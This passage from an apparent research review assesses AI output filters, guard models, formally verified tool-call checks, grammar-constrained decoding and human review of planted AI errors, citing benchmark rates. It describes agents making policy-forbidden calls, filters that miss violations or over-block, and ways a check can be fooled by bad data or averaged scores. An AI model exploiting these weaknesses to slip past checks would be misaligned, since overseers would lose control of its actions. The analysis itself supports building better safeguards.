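FinGuard's training and test data come from the same synthetic pipeline, so the questions share a style that FinGuard may have learned along with the rules. The experts also saw the models' labels before confirming or changing them. Automation bias could therefore have left some of the models' mistakes in the test, and repeating those mistakes would raise FinGuard's score. Discarding the 30 disputed pairs probably made the test easier too.

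A smaller experiment suggests that the shared pipeline matters. Three experts wrote 100 violating questions by hand, based on ten policy documents that FinGuard had not seen. FinGuard's F1 score on them was 68.42, which means it caught 52%, since precision is automatically 100% when there are no compliant questions. On questions from the original pipeline in the same category, consumer rights, it must have caught at least 80%. The new questions had different authors and were based on different policies, so the experiment can't show which change caused the drop.

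Further automatic training on the new documents, without any hand-labelled examples, raised F1 substantially to 93.62, which means a catch rate of 88%. But a filter that flagged everything would have scored 100 on this test, so the test provides no evidence about false alarms.

The other major limit is that violations make up 30.9% of the answers, probably far more than in the output of a bank's customer service tool. If only 1% of answers were violations, and FinGuard caught 85% of those and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the rest, only about one flag in nine would be correct.

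More importantly, nearly all of those violating answers respond to a violating question, so FinGuard's score mostly measures how well it detects a model helping someone break the rules. Only 2.9% of the pairs, or about 30, combine a harmless question with a violating answer. These most closely resemble ordinary errors, in which a customer asks something reasonable and the model gets the rules wrong. Dou and colleagues don't report how many of them FinGuard caught.

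*Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark based on written policies from several fields, reports both catch rates and false alarm rates. On the policies of California State University, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail caught 59.5% of violations on average, with a false alarm rate of 4.6%. LLM Guard caught 77.5% with a false alarm rate of 6.7%, but its catch rate ranged from 32% to 90% depending on the type of risk. An organisation that knew only the average could badly overestimate its protection against some risks.

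### Web agents and written policies

Some AI outputs are actions, such as those of a web agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by operating websites. An organization using one may forbid it to buy alcohol or spend more than $200. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) presents PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark that tests whether filters can detect breaches of such policies. It pairs 733 logs of agents' actions with 2,195 policies, most of which are simple rules, such as requiring confirmation before a deletion. The researchers selected 59,997 pairs, and in 42.4% of them the logged actions violate the policy.

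They also trained a small guard model, PolicyGuard-4B, which reached an F1 of 87.6 on the test set. It made 1,091 errors on 12,000 pairs, and 90.3% of those errors were missed violations. If the test set has the same share of violations as the whole benchmark, PolicyGuard-4B caught about 81% of violations and wrongly flagged about 1.5% of compliant logs.

Easy cases may partly explain the low false alarm rate. To balance the data, Wen and colleagues paired some logs with randomly chosen policies that the logs didn't violate, and a filter can often clear a log when the policy has little to do with it. The labels, most of which came from another language model, are also uncertain. When people relabelled 287 pairs, they agreed with 89.8% of the original labels. PolicyGuard-4B agreed with about 90%, so this benchmark can hardly measure further improvement.

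General guard models failed almost completely. Llama Guard 3 scored 59.5, the same score a filter would get by flagging everything, and Llama Guard 2 flagged almost nothing. Both screen for harmful content such as violence, which doesn't include buying a second cake against company policy. But several larger general-purpose models did as well as PolicyGuard-4B when prompted with the policy. Llama-3.3-70B scored 88.8 and Gemma-3-12B scored 87.7. The advantage of specialised training here was mainly speed and cost.

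Many of the remaining misses involved limits on a total across several actions, conditions on when an action is allowed, or a missing final confirmation. Total spending and missing steps are hard to check because, as with total doses and missing warnings, no single action is the violation.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect violations from the opening actions alone. PolicyGuard-4B was right in 91% of cases when given one action and 82% when given five. The 91% score is weak evidence that a filter can foresee a breach, because Llama-3.2-3B, which caught fewer than a fifth of the violations in complete logs, matched it. A model that rarely flags anything can score that well only if few of the one-action extracts count as violations.

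In a live simulation, PolicyGuard-4B checked each action before the agent carried it out and made the agent try again whenever it flagged one. It blocked 72% of the proposed actions that broke a policy. The share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a policy rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. This was a useful gain, but the agent still failed to finish most tasks or broke a policy while doing them.

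### Prescriptions and patient facts

*MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a filter can use facts about the patient, as the warfarin case requires, and gives ibuprofen with warfarin as an example. The benchmark contains 5,001 invented prescriptions, each with a patient profile of 20 fields, including allergies, kidney function and current medicines. The filter must decide whether the prescription is safe for that patient and identify any of 17 kinds of risk. The test set uses 11 medicines that do not appear in the training data.

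| Model | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Without special training* | | |
| Llama Guard (7B) | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.4% | 80.3% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 89.1% | 56.4% |
| MedGemma-4B, a medical model | 92.3% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.1% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.2% | 15.0% |
| *With special training* | | |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on worked examples | 96.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, also trained to write a check of each risk | 96.0% | 7.2% |

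Without special training, the models differed mainly in how readily they flagged outputs. Removing the patient profile barely changed their verdicts. In the warfarin case, connecting the filter to the medication list is necessary but may not be enough, because a filter without special training might make little use of the list.

Training on examples that linked each risk to a field in the profile raised the catch rate, but many models then flagged safe prescriptions just because the patient had a chronic illness or took several medicines. To reduce these false alarms, Khosravi and colleagues trained the models to write down the evidence for each of the 17 risks before giving a verdict. Putting an already completed check in the prompt didn't have the same effect. Fox and colleagues found a similar improvement when a model listed the facts in a transcript before looking for omissions, though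 the specific questions in Khosravi's study concerned known risks.

A catch rate of 96% with a false alarm rate of 7.2% is the best evidence so far that a filter can handle a constraint that depends on context. These rates come from tidy, synthetic profiles, but real records are often incomplete or written as free text. On data from real patients, the models found most of the hazards but flagged several kinds of risk per patient, and only 27% to 41% of those flags were correct. The labels for these patients were rough, so the true precision may be higher.

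The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* covers a wider range of medical rules, including patient privacy and limits on a system's professional role. Its largest model achieved an average F1 of 87.4 across 11 sets of paired safe and unsafe answers, which implies an average catch rate of at least 78%. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 66.7. Licensed physicians checked 500 test cases in each of three areas and agreed with 96% to 99% of the labels, so the labels are fairly reliable. However, the developers designed both the filter and the test.

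### Claims that need a source

A false statement can comply with every rule about tone, scope and warnings. To detect it, a filter needs a source to compare it with, such as the patient's record, a product prospectus or a court judgment. The filter must separate the output into claims, find the relevant passage for each one, and decide whether the passage supports the claim.

The smallest LingSante model, with access to a search tool, averaged 73.9% accuracy on two medical tests of this ability. One, MedHallu, concerns false or unsupported medical answers. The other uses multiple-choice questions to test whether the model can recognise that none of the substantive options is correct. Accuracy combines misses and false alarms, so this figure doesn't show the rate of either. But a filter that is wrong in about a quarter of cases is clearly too unreliable to act alone.

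Kocoń and colleagues found a similar weakness when they used a language model to grade other models' answers. Human raters agreed with 98.4% of its verdicts on whether an answer wrongly included harmful content, but with only 77.6% of its verdicts on whether an answer was factually correct. The model tended to overrate factual accuracy, so a filter with the same bias would miss violations.

Citations add another difficulty, because a real source may not apply to the case. In one of the LingSante report's examples, an answer cites an American guideline to recommend a statin for a patient whose LDL cholesterol is 195 mg/dL. The guideline exists and recommends statins, but not for patients with levels above 190. A statin may still be right for this patient, but the citation doesn't support it.

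Legal citations present the same problem. A database can confirm that a case exists, but checking whether it supports the argument and applies in the relevant jurisdiction requires judging meaning. None of the benchmarks discussed here measures a catch rate or false alarm rate for legal citations, so they can't justify relying on a guard model for that task.

### The cost of over-blocking

A filter over-blocks when it stops outputs that comply with the rules. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) measures this for guard models that screen patients' questions. Versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of harmful questions. Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions, and ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%. Blocking had another drawback, because a standard message replaced refusals that the model would have tailored to the question.

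These rates don't carry over to other tasks. ShieldGemma-2B wrongly blocked 1.3% of harmless questions in that study but wrongly flagged 56.4% of safe prescriptions in MedGuardBench, so an organisation that relied on the wrong benchmark could misestimate its false alarm rate by a factor of forty.

For the clinic with 960 compliant drafts among 1,000, a false alarm rate of 1.3% would produce about 12 needless flags, a rate of 7.2% about 69, and a rate of 56.4% about 541. If a physician spends three minutes on each flag, reviewing them would take about 40 minutes, three and a half hours and 27 hours, respectively. *TWGuard* reports from experience in deployment that false alarms noticeably worsen the service for users and raise maintenance costs.

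Training a filter to catch the last few violations can greatly increase its false alarms. Khosravi and colleagues trained models with a method that rewarded them for naming the right risks and penalised missed violations most heavily. It raised ShieldGemma-2B's catch rate from 95.3% to 98.4%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 15.4% to 40.1%. At these rates, the retrained filter would catch about one more of the clinic's 40 violations and wrongly flag about 237 more of its 960 compliant drafts. The same training reduced false alarms on some other models, including Qwen3-4B, so developers have to test the trade-off on the model they plan to use.

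### Whether a filter shares the generator's mistakes

A filter and a drafting model from the same family may have learned the same false beliefs. Earlier evidence makes this plausible, since any two of the four AI models that judged synthetic legal images were often wrong about the same ones. A direct test would compare how often a filter misses violations written by different models. For example, if a filter based on Qwen missed a larger share of violations written by Qwen models than of equally difficult ones written by other models, that would be evidence of shared mistakes.

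None of the benchmarks here reports this comparison. FinGuard's data would suit it well, because the answers came from several model families, including Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek, but the published scores combine them. The problem may also not show up in those scores, since Qwen models wrote many of the questions and answers, voted on the labels and provided the basis for the filter. An error common to Qwen models could pass through every stage unless an expert noticed it.

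There is good evidence that a filter can be useful even when it comes from the same model family as the model it checks. Training raised the F1 of PolicyGuard-4B's base model from 53 to 88, and FinGuard's base model improved from 23 to 85 on answers. Checking an output against a stated rule is a different task from writing the output, and training can make a model much better at checking. For example, a drafting model may recommend ibuprofen to a patient who takes warfarin because nothing prompted it to consider the warfarin, while a filter from the same family is trained to check every medicine on the patient's list.

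Factual mistakes are more worrying. The medicines in the MedGuardBench test set were absent from the training data, so the filters had to rely on what their underlying models had already learned about them. If the underlying model has learned that a dangerous combination is safe, extra training on other medicines is unlikely to correct this, and a drafting model from the same family may well make the same mistake. Giving the filter access to a drug reference would help more than changing its instructions.

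In Guard's repair step, the model that made the mistake also writes the revision, so it may remove the wording that triggered the flag and keep the underlying mistake.

### Speed, consistency and retesting

The strongest argument for specialised filters is that they are practical. PolicyGuard-4B is about as accurate as Llama-3.3-70B but takes 22.5 milliseconds per check on a single high-end processor, compared with 305 milliseconds for the larger model. Its delay is negligible for an agent that takes nearly three seconds over each action, so an organisation can check every output. The model is also small enough to run on the organisation's own computers, so confidential records don't have to leave the building.

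The filter also applies the same standard all day, because its verdict on a draft doesn't depend on how many it has already checked. If engineers set it to always choose the most probable reply, it should give the same verdict whenever it checks the same text. It still makes mistakes, but they are repeatable, so engineers can find a type of draft it misses and work on that.

The greatest advantage of these filters may be that they can be retested quickly. A filter that takes 22.5 milliseconds per case can run all 12,000 test cases in PolicyGuardBench in four and a half minutes, while a person who spent three minutes on each would need 600 hours. Engineers can repeat the test whenever they change the drafting model, the policy or the threshold, and reverse the change if the catch rate falls. This matters in finance, where regulators revise their rules and a filter trained on last year's documents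 gradually becomes outdated. FinGuard's improvement from 52% to 88% on new policies suggests that updating a filter can also be quick.

Specialised filters can also handle some unfamiliar material. When Wen and colleagues left one type of website out of the training data, accuracy on that type averaged 90.8%, compared with 93.3% on the types included. The loss was small, but all the websites came from the same simulated environment.

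To benefit fully from retesting, an organisation needs enough test cases drawn from its own outputs. If a filter catches 90% of 300 known violations, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. With 30 violations, it is about 11 points. FinGuard's test has about that many cases in which a harmless question gets a violating answer. If 1% of drafts break a rule, collecting 300 genuine violations would mean reading about 30,000 drafts, which helps to explain why developers rely so heavily on synthetic violations.

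## Tests of rule-based and formally verified checks

A rule-based check can guarantee that it catches violations, because people can inspect its logic and sometimes prove mathematically that it is correct. Nobody can work out from a guard model's code which violations it will miss, so its miss rate has to be measured with hundreds of test cases. The rule-based guarantee holds only if a program can decide whether an output breaks the rule, the facts the check uses are true, and every output passes through the check before it takes effect.

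### A dose limit and how it fails

In an invented example, a clinic limits a children's medicine to 60 mg a day for each kilogram of body weight. The check compares two numbers:

dose × doses per day ≤ 60 mg × weight in kilograms

For a child who weighs 12 kg, the ceiling is 720 mg a day. If a draft recommends 240 mg four times a day, the total is 960 mg, so the check blocks it. For this rule, the catch rate is 100% and the false alarm rate is zero, and the clinic can confirm both by reading one line of code.

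If a nurse weighs the child at 26 pounds (about 12 kg) but types 26 into the field for kilograms, the ceiling becomes 1,560 mg and the same draft passes. The code works as designed, but the child gets a third more than the limit for their actual weight. The clinic could add a check that compares weight with age, but that would miss smaller mistakes.

The dose may also appear only in free text, such as "one spoonful with each meal and another if she wakes in the night". A program that searches for a number followed by "mg" won't find it. If the program skips the check when it finds no dose, the draft passes. If it rejects the draft instead, it also rejects every harmless draft that mentions the medicine without a dose.

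One solution is to have the model enter the dose in fixed fields and let ordinary software write the sentence from them. The check then applies to the same number the parent sees, although the model could still mention a second dose elsewhere in the reply.

The guarantee also no longer holds if someone changes the text after the check. If a physician changes 180 mg to 240 mg, the filter has to run again when the physician presses "send".

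### What LeanGuard checks and proves

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) is a check of this kind for AI agents that act through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "cancel this order" or "refund this amount". It intercepts each call before the call runs and compares it with a policy written in Lean 4, a programming language that also lets people write mathematical proofs for a computer to verify.

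Tool calls largely avoid the free-text problem because the order number and the amount are in named fields. LeanGuard takes its facts from the company's database and its own log of earlier events, so an agent can't get a refund approved by claiming that the customer agreed to it.

A policy contains three types of rules:

- **Permits** place an action in an authorised class. LeanGuard denies any action that has no permit.
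- **Requirements** add conditions, for example that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange.
- **Prohibitions** block an action outright, whatever permits it has.

LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permit holds, every applicable requirement holds, no applicable prohibition holds, and no part of the evaluation ends in an error. Rules can also refer to the past, for example by requiring an agent to look up a booking before canceling it.

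The condition about errors covers missing evidence. Suppose a rule allows a refund if the order has not already had one, and the field that records refunds is empty because of a fault. Simple code would look for a refund, find none and approve the payment. LeanGuard distinguishes "no" from "unknown" and denies the call when an unknown matters. In the dose example, a missing weight would stop the draft. Technical faults therefore block some legitimate work. In the experiments below, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, 72 of them because of faults in the software around it rather than breaches of policy.

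Sankar and colleagues wrote a separate mathematical definition of what each rule means, then proved that the code that applies the policy matches this definition for every possible history of events, including those nobody thought to test. A computer verifies the proof when engineers build the policy, so nothing needs to be proved during a conversation.

However, the proof does not show that the database is accurate or that the rules match the company's written policy. A language model drafted the rules, and people corrected them by hand. LeanGuard would consistently enforce any mistake they missed.

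### LeanGuard on customer-service tasks

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers ask an agent for help with shopping, flights or phone service. Each business has a written policy, and the researchers translated the parts that can be enforced by checking tool calls into 45 rules. Five fairly small Qwen models attempted 278 tasks without a guard, with LeanGuard, and with LeanGuard plus feedback. The feedback names the rule that a denied call broke and gives the agent a hint.

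| | No guard | LeanGuard | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed calls that the formal rules forbid | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Episodes that a model judge flagged | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

LeanGuard's zeros are guaranteed by the test's design, because the same rules define forbidden calls and block them. They confirm that the software works. The more informative figure is the 33 forbidden calls made without a guard, in 28 of 1,390 episodes (2.0%). The true number is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether the customer had consented. ToolSafe, another guard for agents, reduced the share of episodes with forbidden calls only to 1.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. This comparison favours LeanGuard, because its own rules defined the violations.

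The judge was a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, that looked for breaches of the full written policy, including parts with no formal rule. LeanGuard had allowed every call that the judge flagged in the guarded episodes, so none of the flags concerned a formal violation. Across both guarded arrangements there were 182 flagged calls:

| Reason for the flag | Calls |
|---|---|
| The judge saw no valid consent, but LeanGuard had a record of it | 71 |
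| The judge lacked facts that LeanGuard had | 37 |
| Transfer to a human agent, which no formal rule covers | 23 |
| Order in which the agent handled the customer's requests | 23 |
| No consent for an action where no formal rule requires it | 18 |
| Calls that only read data | 5 |
| Other | 5 |

Many of these flags look like mistakes by the judge. For instance, it flagged agents for switching on roaming even though the system's data showed that the customer was abroad, and for the order in which they handled requests, which the written policy doesn't regulate. These two groups make up 60 of the 182 flags. The 41 flags about transfers and uncovered consent are more likely to reflect real gaps in the formal rules.

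The 71 disputes over recorded consent are harder to interpret because the consent records were sometimes faulty. A separate model produced them by simulating the screen on which customers confirm an action, and an audit found errors such as an approval that omitted the customer's payment limit. In those cases LeanGuard applied its rules correctly to a false record, just as the dose check did with the wrong weight.

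The 5.6% is therefore not a reliable measure of the breaches that remain, because some flags are wrong, the judge may have missed other breaches, and the judge and the agent were the same model whenever Qwen3.8-27B was the agent. The fall from 9.7% is more reliable than either figure alone because the same judge assessed both sets of episodes. It suggests that formal rules prevent a substantial share of policy breaches, but not all of them.

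LeanGuard also lowered task success. Success fell by 3.8 points when it only denied calls and by 1.8 points when it also gave feedback, though the smaller drop could be chance. The loss was concentrated in retail, where success fell by 7.9 points even with feedback. This may be because two of the formal rules were stricter than the written policy, including one that limits how often an agent may modify a retail order. Those two rules stopped 164 calls. Feedback raised the share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly, but only from 5.5% to 9.1%.

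Sankar and colleagues also tried repairing denied calls without the model. After the experiments, a program searched for a small change to each call and a proof that the policy allowed the result. It succeeded for 88 of the 252 denials caused by wrong values, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these repairs sent a refund to the original payment method. Unlike a model's own revision, such a repair is guaranteed to satisfy the formal policy, but the customer may not want the altered transaction. The agents never received the repairs, so the effect on task success is unknown.

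LeanGuard doesn't check what the agent writes to the customer, so an agent can give the wrong deadline for a refund without breaking any of LeanGuard's rules. This is a serious limitation for clinics and banks that use models to draft text, because its guarantee would cover only the fields that software can separate from the prose.

### Averages and vetoes

In LeanGuard, one unmet requirement is enough to stop a call. Other systems average the results of their checks. Sundar and Morabia (2026), in *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense*, describe a system at eBay that writes summaries of evidence for contesting disputed payments. It generates several candidates at once and gives each a result between 0 and 1 on checks for personal data, disallowed content, correct format and rules specific to payment disputes. It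 then calculates a weighted average:

compliance score = sum of (weight × result) ÷ sum of weights

The system stops when a candidate reaches a set threshold. Otherwise it keeps generating until its time runs out.

An average score can hide a serious failure. Suppose the passing threshold is 85%. An essential check, that a summary must not claim a delivery the tracking record contradicts, has a weight of 3, and 20 minor checks have a weight of 1 each. A summary that fails only the essential check scores 20 out of 23, or about 87%, and passes.

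| Candidate | Claim about delivery | Minor checks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | False | 20 of 20 | 20/23, or 87% |
| B | True | 16 of 20 | 19/23, or 83% |

The system would choose A. Raising the threshold to 90% would stop A, but it wouldn't solve the general problem. If a check carries a share s of the total weight, an output that fails only that check scores 1 − s, so the failure blocks the output only if s is greater than 1 minus the threshold. With a threshold of 90%, a check needs more than a tenth of the total weight to block an output alone, and at most nine checks can have that much weight.

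Sundar and Morabia don't describe a veto that would prevent this. Their paper is also inconsistent about what happens when no candidate reaches the threshold. The main algorithm returns the best candidate anyway. According to a diagram's caption, such cases go to human review, and according to a comment in another algorithm, the system returns only compliant output. The production code is private, so outsiders can't tell which description is accurate.

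The paper reports that a typical run makes five attempts within 20 seconds and "reaches 91% compliance". This could mean 9% of outputs fail or the typical output scores 91%. Neither reading shows how many outputs failed an essential check. The paper also reports a higher rate of disputes won, but a summary can help win a dispute and still break a rule.

A safer design would reject any candidate that fails an essential check and use the average only to rank the rest. But false alarms would accumulate. If ten checks each wrongly reject 2% of compliant outputs, and their errors are independent, together they reject about 18%. This design therefore works best with exact rule-based checks, which have few false alarms when their data are good.

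Generating new drafts until one passes is also risky if the check is imperfect. Suppose that 90% of the drafts for an awkward request break a rule, and that the check catches 90% of violations and never rejects a good draft. With one attempt, the system has a 9% chance of delivering a violation. With up to five independent attempts, that chance rises to 31%. The chance of delivering a good answer also rises, from 10% to 34%, but for requests like this it may be better to stop after one failure and ask a person.

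### Constraining the model while it writes

An organisation can restrict what the model can write instead of checking a finished draft. In grammar-constrained decoding, an engineer supplies a grammar, a formal description of every acceptable text. Before the model picks each token (a word or word fragment), software removes the tokens that could not lead to an acceptable text, so a finished output always fits the grammar.

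Constraining a model's output with a grammar can guarantee that a reply has a dose field with a number and a unit, and that a required warning appears word for word. The second guarantee is useful because filters often miss omissions. But a grammar mostly controls form. A fixed grammar that accepts "240 mg" accepts it for every child. If the grammar requires a number, the model must supply one even when it should ask for the child's weight instead.

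*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) reports tests on MLIR, a family of programming languages used inside compilers. Grammars helped little because the models kept inventing operations that don't exist, and the grammars accepted them.

Their alternative is the learned prefix filter, a short program that detects one model's typical mistakes from the opening part of an output. The researchers collect samples from the model and use a trusted checker, such as a compiler, to identify the invalid ones. They group these by type of error, have another language model write filters for each group, and keep only filters that reject no more than about 1% of valid samples. When the model is in use, the filters run after each token. If one is triggered, the system abandons the draft, rules out that path and starts again.

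| Task | Share of the model's own invalid outputs that its filters caught | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising staff conversations without private data | 56% to 95% | 26.5% on average |
| Designing valid, drug-like molecules | 45% to 74% | 31.3% on average |
| Writing MLIR code | 49% to 85% | 60.5% on average |
| Writing TypeScript code | 4% to 99% | 400% and 914% for the two costliest models |

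In one case, the share of TypeScript programs that compiled rose from 16% to 70%, although the paper's abstract gives the gain as "over 60%". One model's MLIR programs improved from 27.5% to 71%. The token overhead depended on how often a model made mistakes and how late in the draft they occurred. The model with 914% overhead made so many mistakes that it used about ten times as many tokens as before. Another model often added stray explanations at the end of its code, so the system had to throw away nearly complete drafts.

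Filters can also replace one kind of error with another. After the first round of filters for the smallest Qwen model, the count of one syntax error in 500 TypeScript samples fell from 260 to 7, while the count of a different error rose from 23 to 51. Kim and colleagues therefore ran three rounds of learning.

The method needs a trusted checker from the start, so it can't create one for rules that depend on meaning. It also works badly when errors are rare. Gemma-12B wrote valid TypeScript 95% of the time, which left only 25 failures to learn from. The filters built for it caught only 4% of its errors. A clinic whose drafts break a rule 4% of the time would have the same shortage of examples.

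Changing the drafting model may require relearning the filters. On MLIR, filters caught an average of 69% of the errors made by the model they were learned from, but only 24% of other models' errors. The gap was smaller for private data in summaries (83% and 68%), because all the models tended to leak names in similar phrases. Whether two models make the same mistakes seems to depend heavily on the task.

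Constraining generation works well with a final check, because the constraints make violations less common and the check stops some of those that remain. In the TypeScript example, 30% of programs still failed after three rounds, but running the compiler on each finished program would identify all of them. If the final check is a guard model, it may catch a smaller share of violations, because the constraints will already have removed the most predictable errors.

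### Translating rules into logic

A formal check is only as good as the translation of the written rule into code. Doing this translation by hand is expensive. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) note in *Law And Order* that Direct File, the US government's tax filing system, took more than two years and $16 million to build. They had language models translate 26 tax forms and their instructions into code, then tested the code on tax returns that accountants had prepared.

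| Model | Correct returns after one attempt | Correct returns after repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 95% |

These figures are for the 2025 tax year. The repair step compared each line of a form with worked examples and had the model rewrite any line that gave the wrong value. A single wrong line can affect many returns. In GPT-5.5's code for 2024, an error in the line that calculates the refund made every return that was due a refund incorrect.

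Even a score of 100% doesn't prove that the code is right, because the test returns exercised only about 73% of its branches, the alternative paths it takes for different taxpayers. Han and colleagues therefore sampled 50 lines of the forms and tried to prove that Claude Opus 5.5's code would match the reference code for every possible input. They succeeded for 43. The other seven differed, six because of errors in the model's code and one because of an error in the reference code, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 where the instructions specify $200,000.

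Tax forms are an easier case because their instructions already spell out each calculation for ordinary taxpayers. Traffic rules are harder because they rely on flexible wording and shared background knowledge (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, 2026).

The most dangerous mistakes are in code that runs without raising an error. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a few legal statements that a model from January 2024 translated into code. The researchers accepted several translations as correct and discovered the errors only while preparing the paper. One faulty check evaluated to true whatever the facts, so as a filter it would have passed everything. The sample is tiny and the model is old, but a newer model could make the same kind of mistake, and a quick test on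 compliant outputs wouldn't reveal it.

Most laws have no reference code to compare with. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested a substitute on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model translated each rule into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. A solver program then checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent. Before any repair, the two versions were equivalent for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law.

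These percentages measure consistency, not accuracy. A correct first translation can fail the test if translating it back introduces a mistake, and a wrong one can pass if both versions leave out the same condition. A separate language model classified about 16% of the rules that passed as changed in meaning, although that model is unreliable on legal text.

The failures that repair did not fix followed a few patterns. Some rules needed a concept that the logical vocabulary lacked, and others combined "and" and "or" in ways that the two translations grouped differently. Translation sometimes reversed the meaning of an exception. When a numerical limit depended on another quantity, the translation often dropped the dependence. The clinic's dose limit depends on the child's weight, so a translation that dropped the weight would apply the same limit to a baby and a teenager.

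## Experiments in which reviewers face planted errors

When a filter has no rule for a mistake, or has a badly translated one, only the human reviewer can stop it. Researchers measure how often reviewers succeed by inserting known mistakes into some AI outputs and leaving others correct. Physicians who reviewed drafted replies in such an experiment missed about two thirds of those with planted errors. Bonuses, explanations and guided research have done little to improve such results, but a warning signal from other AI models has shown some promise.

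### Drafted replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment most like the warfarin case. They gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, including false statements and harmful omissions. The physicians edited the drafts and "sent" them in a simulation, and the researchers checked whether the edits removed the errors. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed 66.6% of the erroneous drafts on average, and only one fixed all four.

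The misses were spread almost evenly over the four drafts, so one unusually obscure error can't explain this result. The average implies about 53 misses out of a possible 80, and at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error in each draft. The physician who caught all four errors may have been lucky rather than exceptional. If every physician had a one in three chance of catching each error, there would be a 22% chance that at least one of the 20 would catch all four.

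In a survey, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. At least four physicians therefore agreed that the drafts were trustworthy but not that they were accurate.

With review alone and a catch rate of one third, the clinic whose model breaks a rule in 40 of every 1,000 drafts would send about 27 of those 40 to patients. But that catch rate is based on four errors and 20 physicians from one hospital system, so another clinic's rate could be quite different.

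The experiment also had no group that wrote replies without AI. Automation bias may explain some of the misses, but a busy physician writing from scratch might also forget to ask about other medicines. The cause matters when a clinic chooses a remedy, because teaching physicians to distrust the draft won't help those who would have overlooked the problem anyway.

### Wrong advice to physicians with AI training

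One possible remedy is to teach reviewers how AI systems fail. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

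Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Three of six recommendations flawed | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

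The 95% confidence interval for the 14-point difference is 8.3 to 19.7 points. The effect on the three flawed cases was probably larger, because the scores average all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the whole raw gap of 11.6 points came from the flawed cases, where the gap would be about 23 points. The average also includes physicians who did not see the errors, since only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

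Bad advice still influenced physicians who had received the training. The experiment had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the training helped.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so we can't tell from it whether AI help is harmful on balance. That depends on how well the physicians would have done alone and how often the advice is wrong. Suppose they score 84.9% on a case with good advice and 23 points less on a case with bad advice. If they would score 75% alone, AI help does more good than harm until about 43% of the advice is wrong. If they would score 82% alone, the limit is about 13%.

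A different trial did include physicians without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, reports that physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access evidently made too little use of good advice, which is the opposite of the problem in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

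Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu responded to the Qazi trial by arguing that wrong advice from a colleague also misleads physicians, and that the aim should be calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the advice is. Their criticism is fair, because a physician who knows that ChatGPT is usually right reasonably gives its recommendations some weight, and will then do badly in a test where half of them are wrong. A reviewer who distrusted everything would do well in that test but would reject much good advice in practice.

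However, a physician can't identify a wrong recommendation just by trusting a system in proportion to its average reliability. If a model is right 95% of the time and the physician trusts it exactly that much, they will still send most of its mistakes unless something about the particular case raises doubt. The comparison with colleagues also leaves out scale, since a model's false belief can appear in every draft on the subject, while a colleague's affects the people who ask that colleague.

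### How much experience protects

Experience could help reviewers doubt AI suggestions when they are wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, and the suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 images.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
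|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were good, the three groups were almost equally accurate. When they were bad, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half the images wrong. An organisation that assessed its reviewers only on good outputs could not detect this difference.

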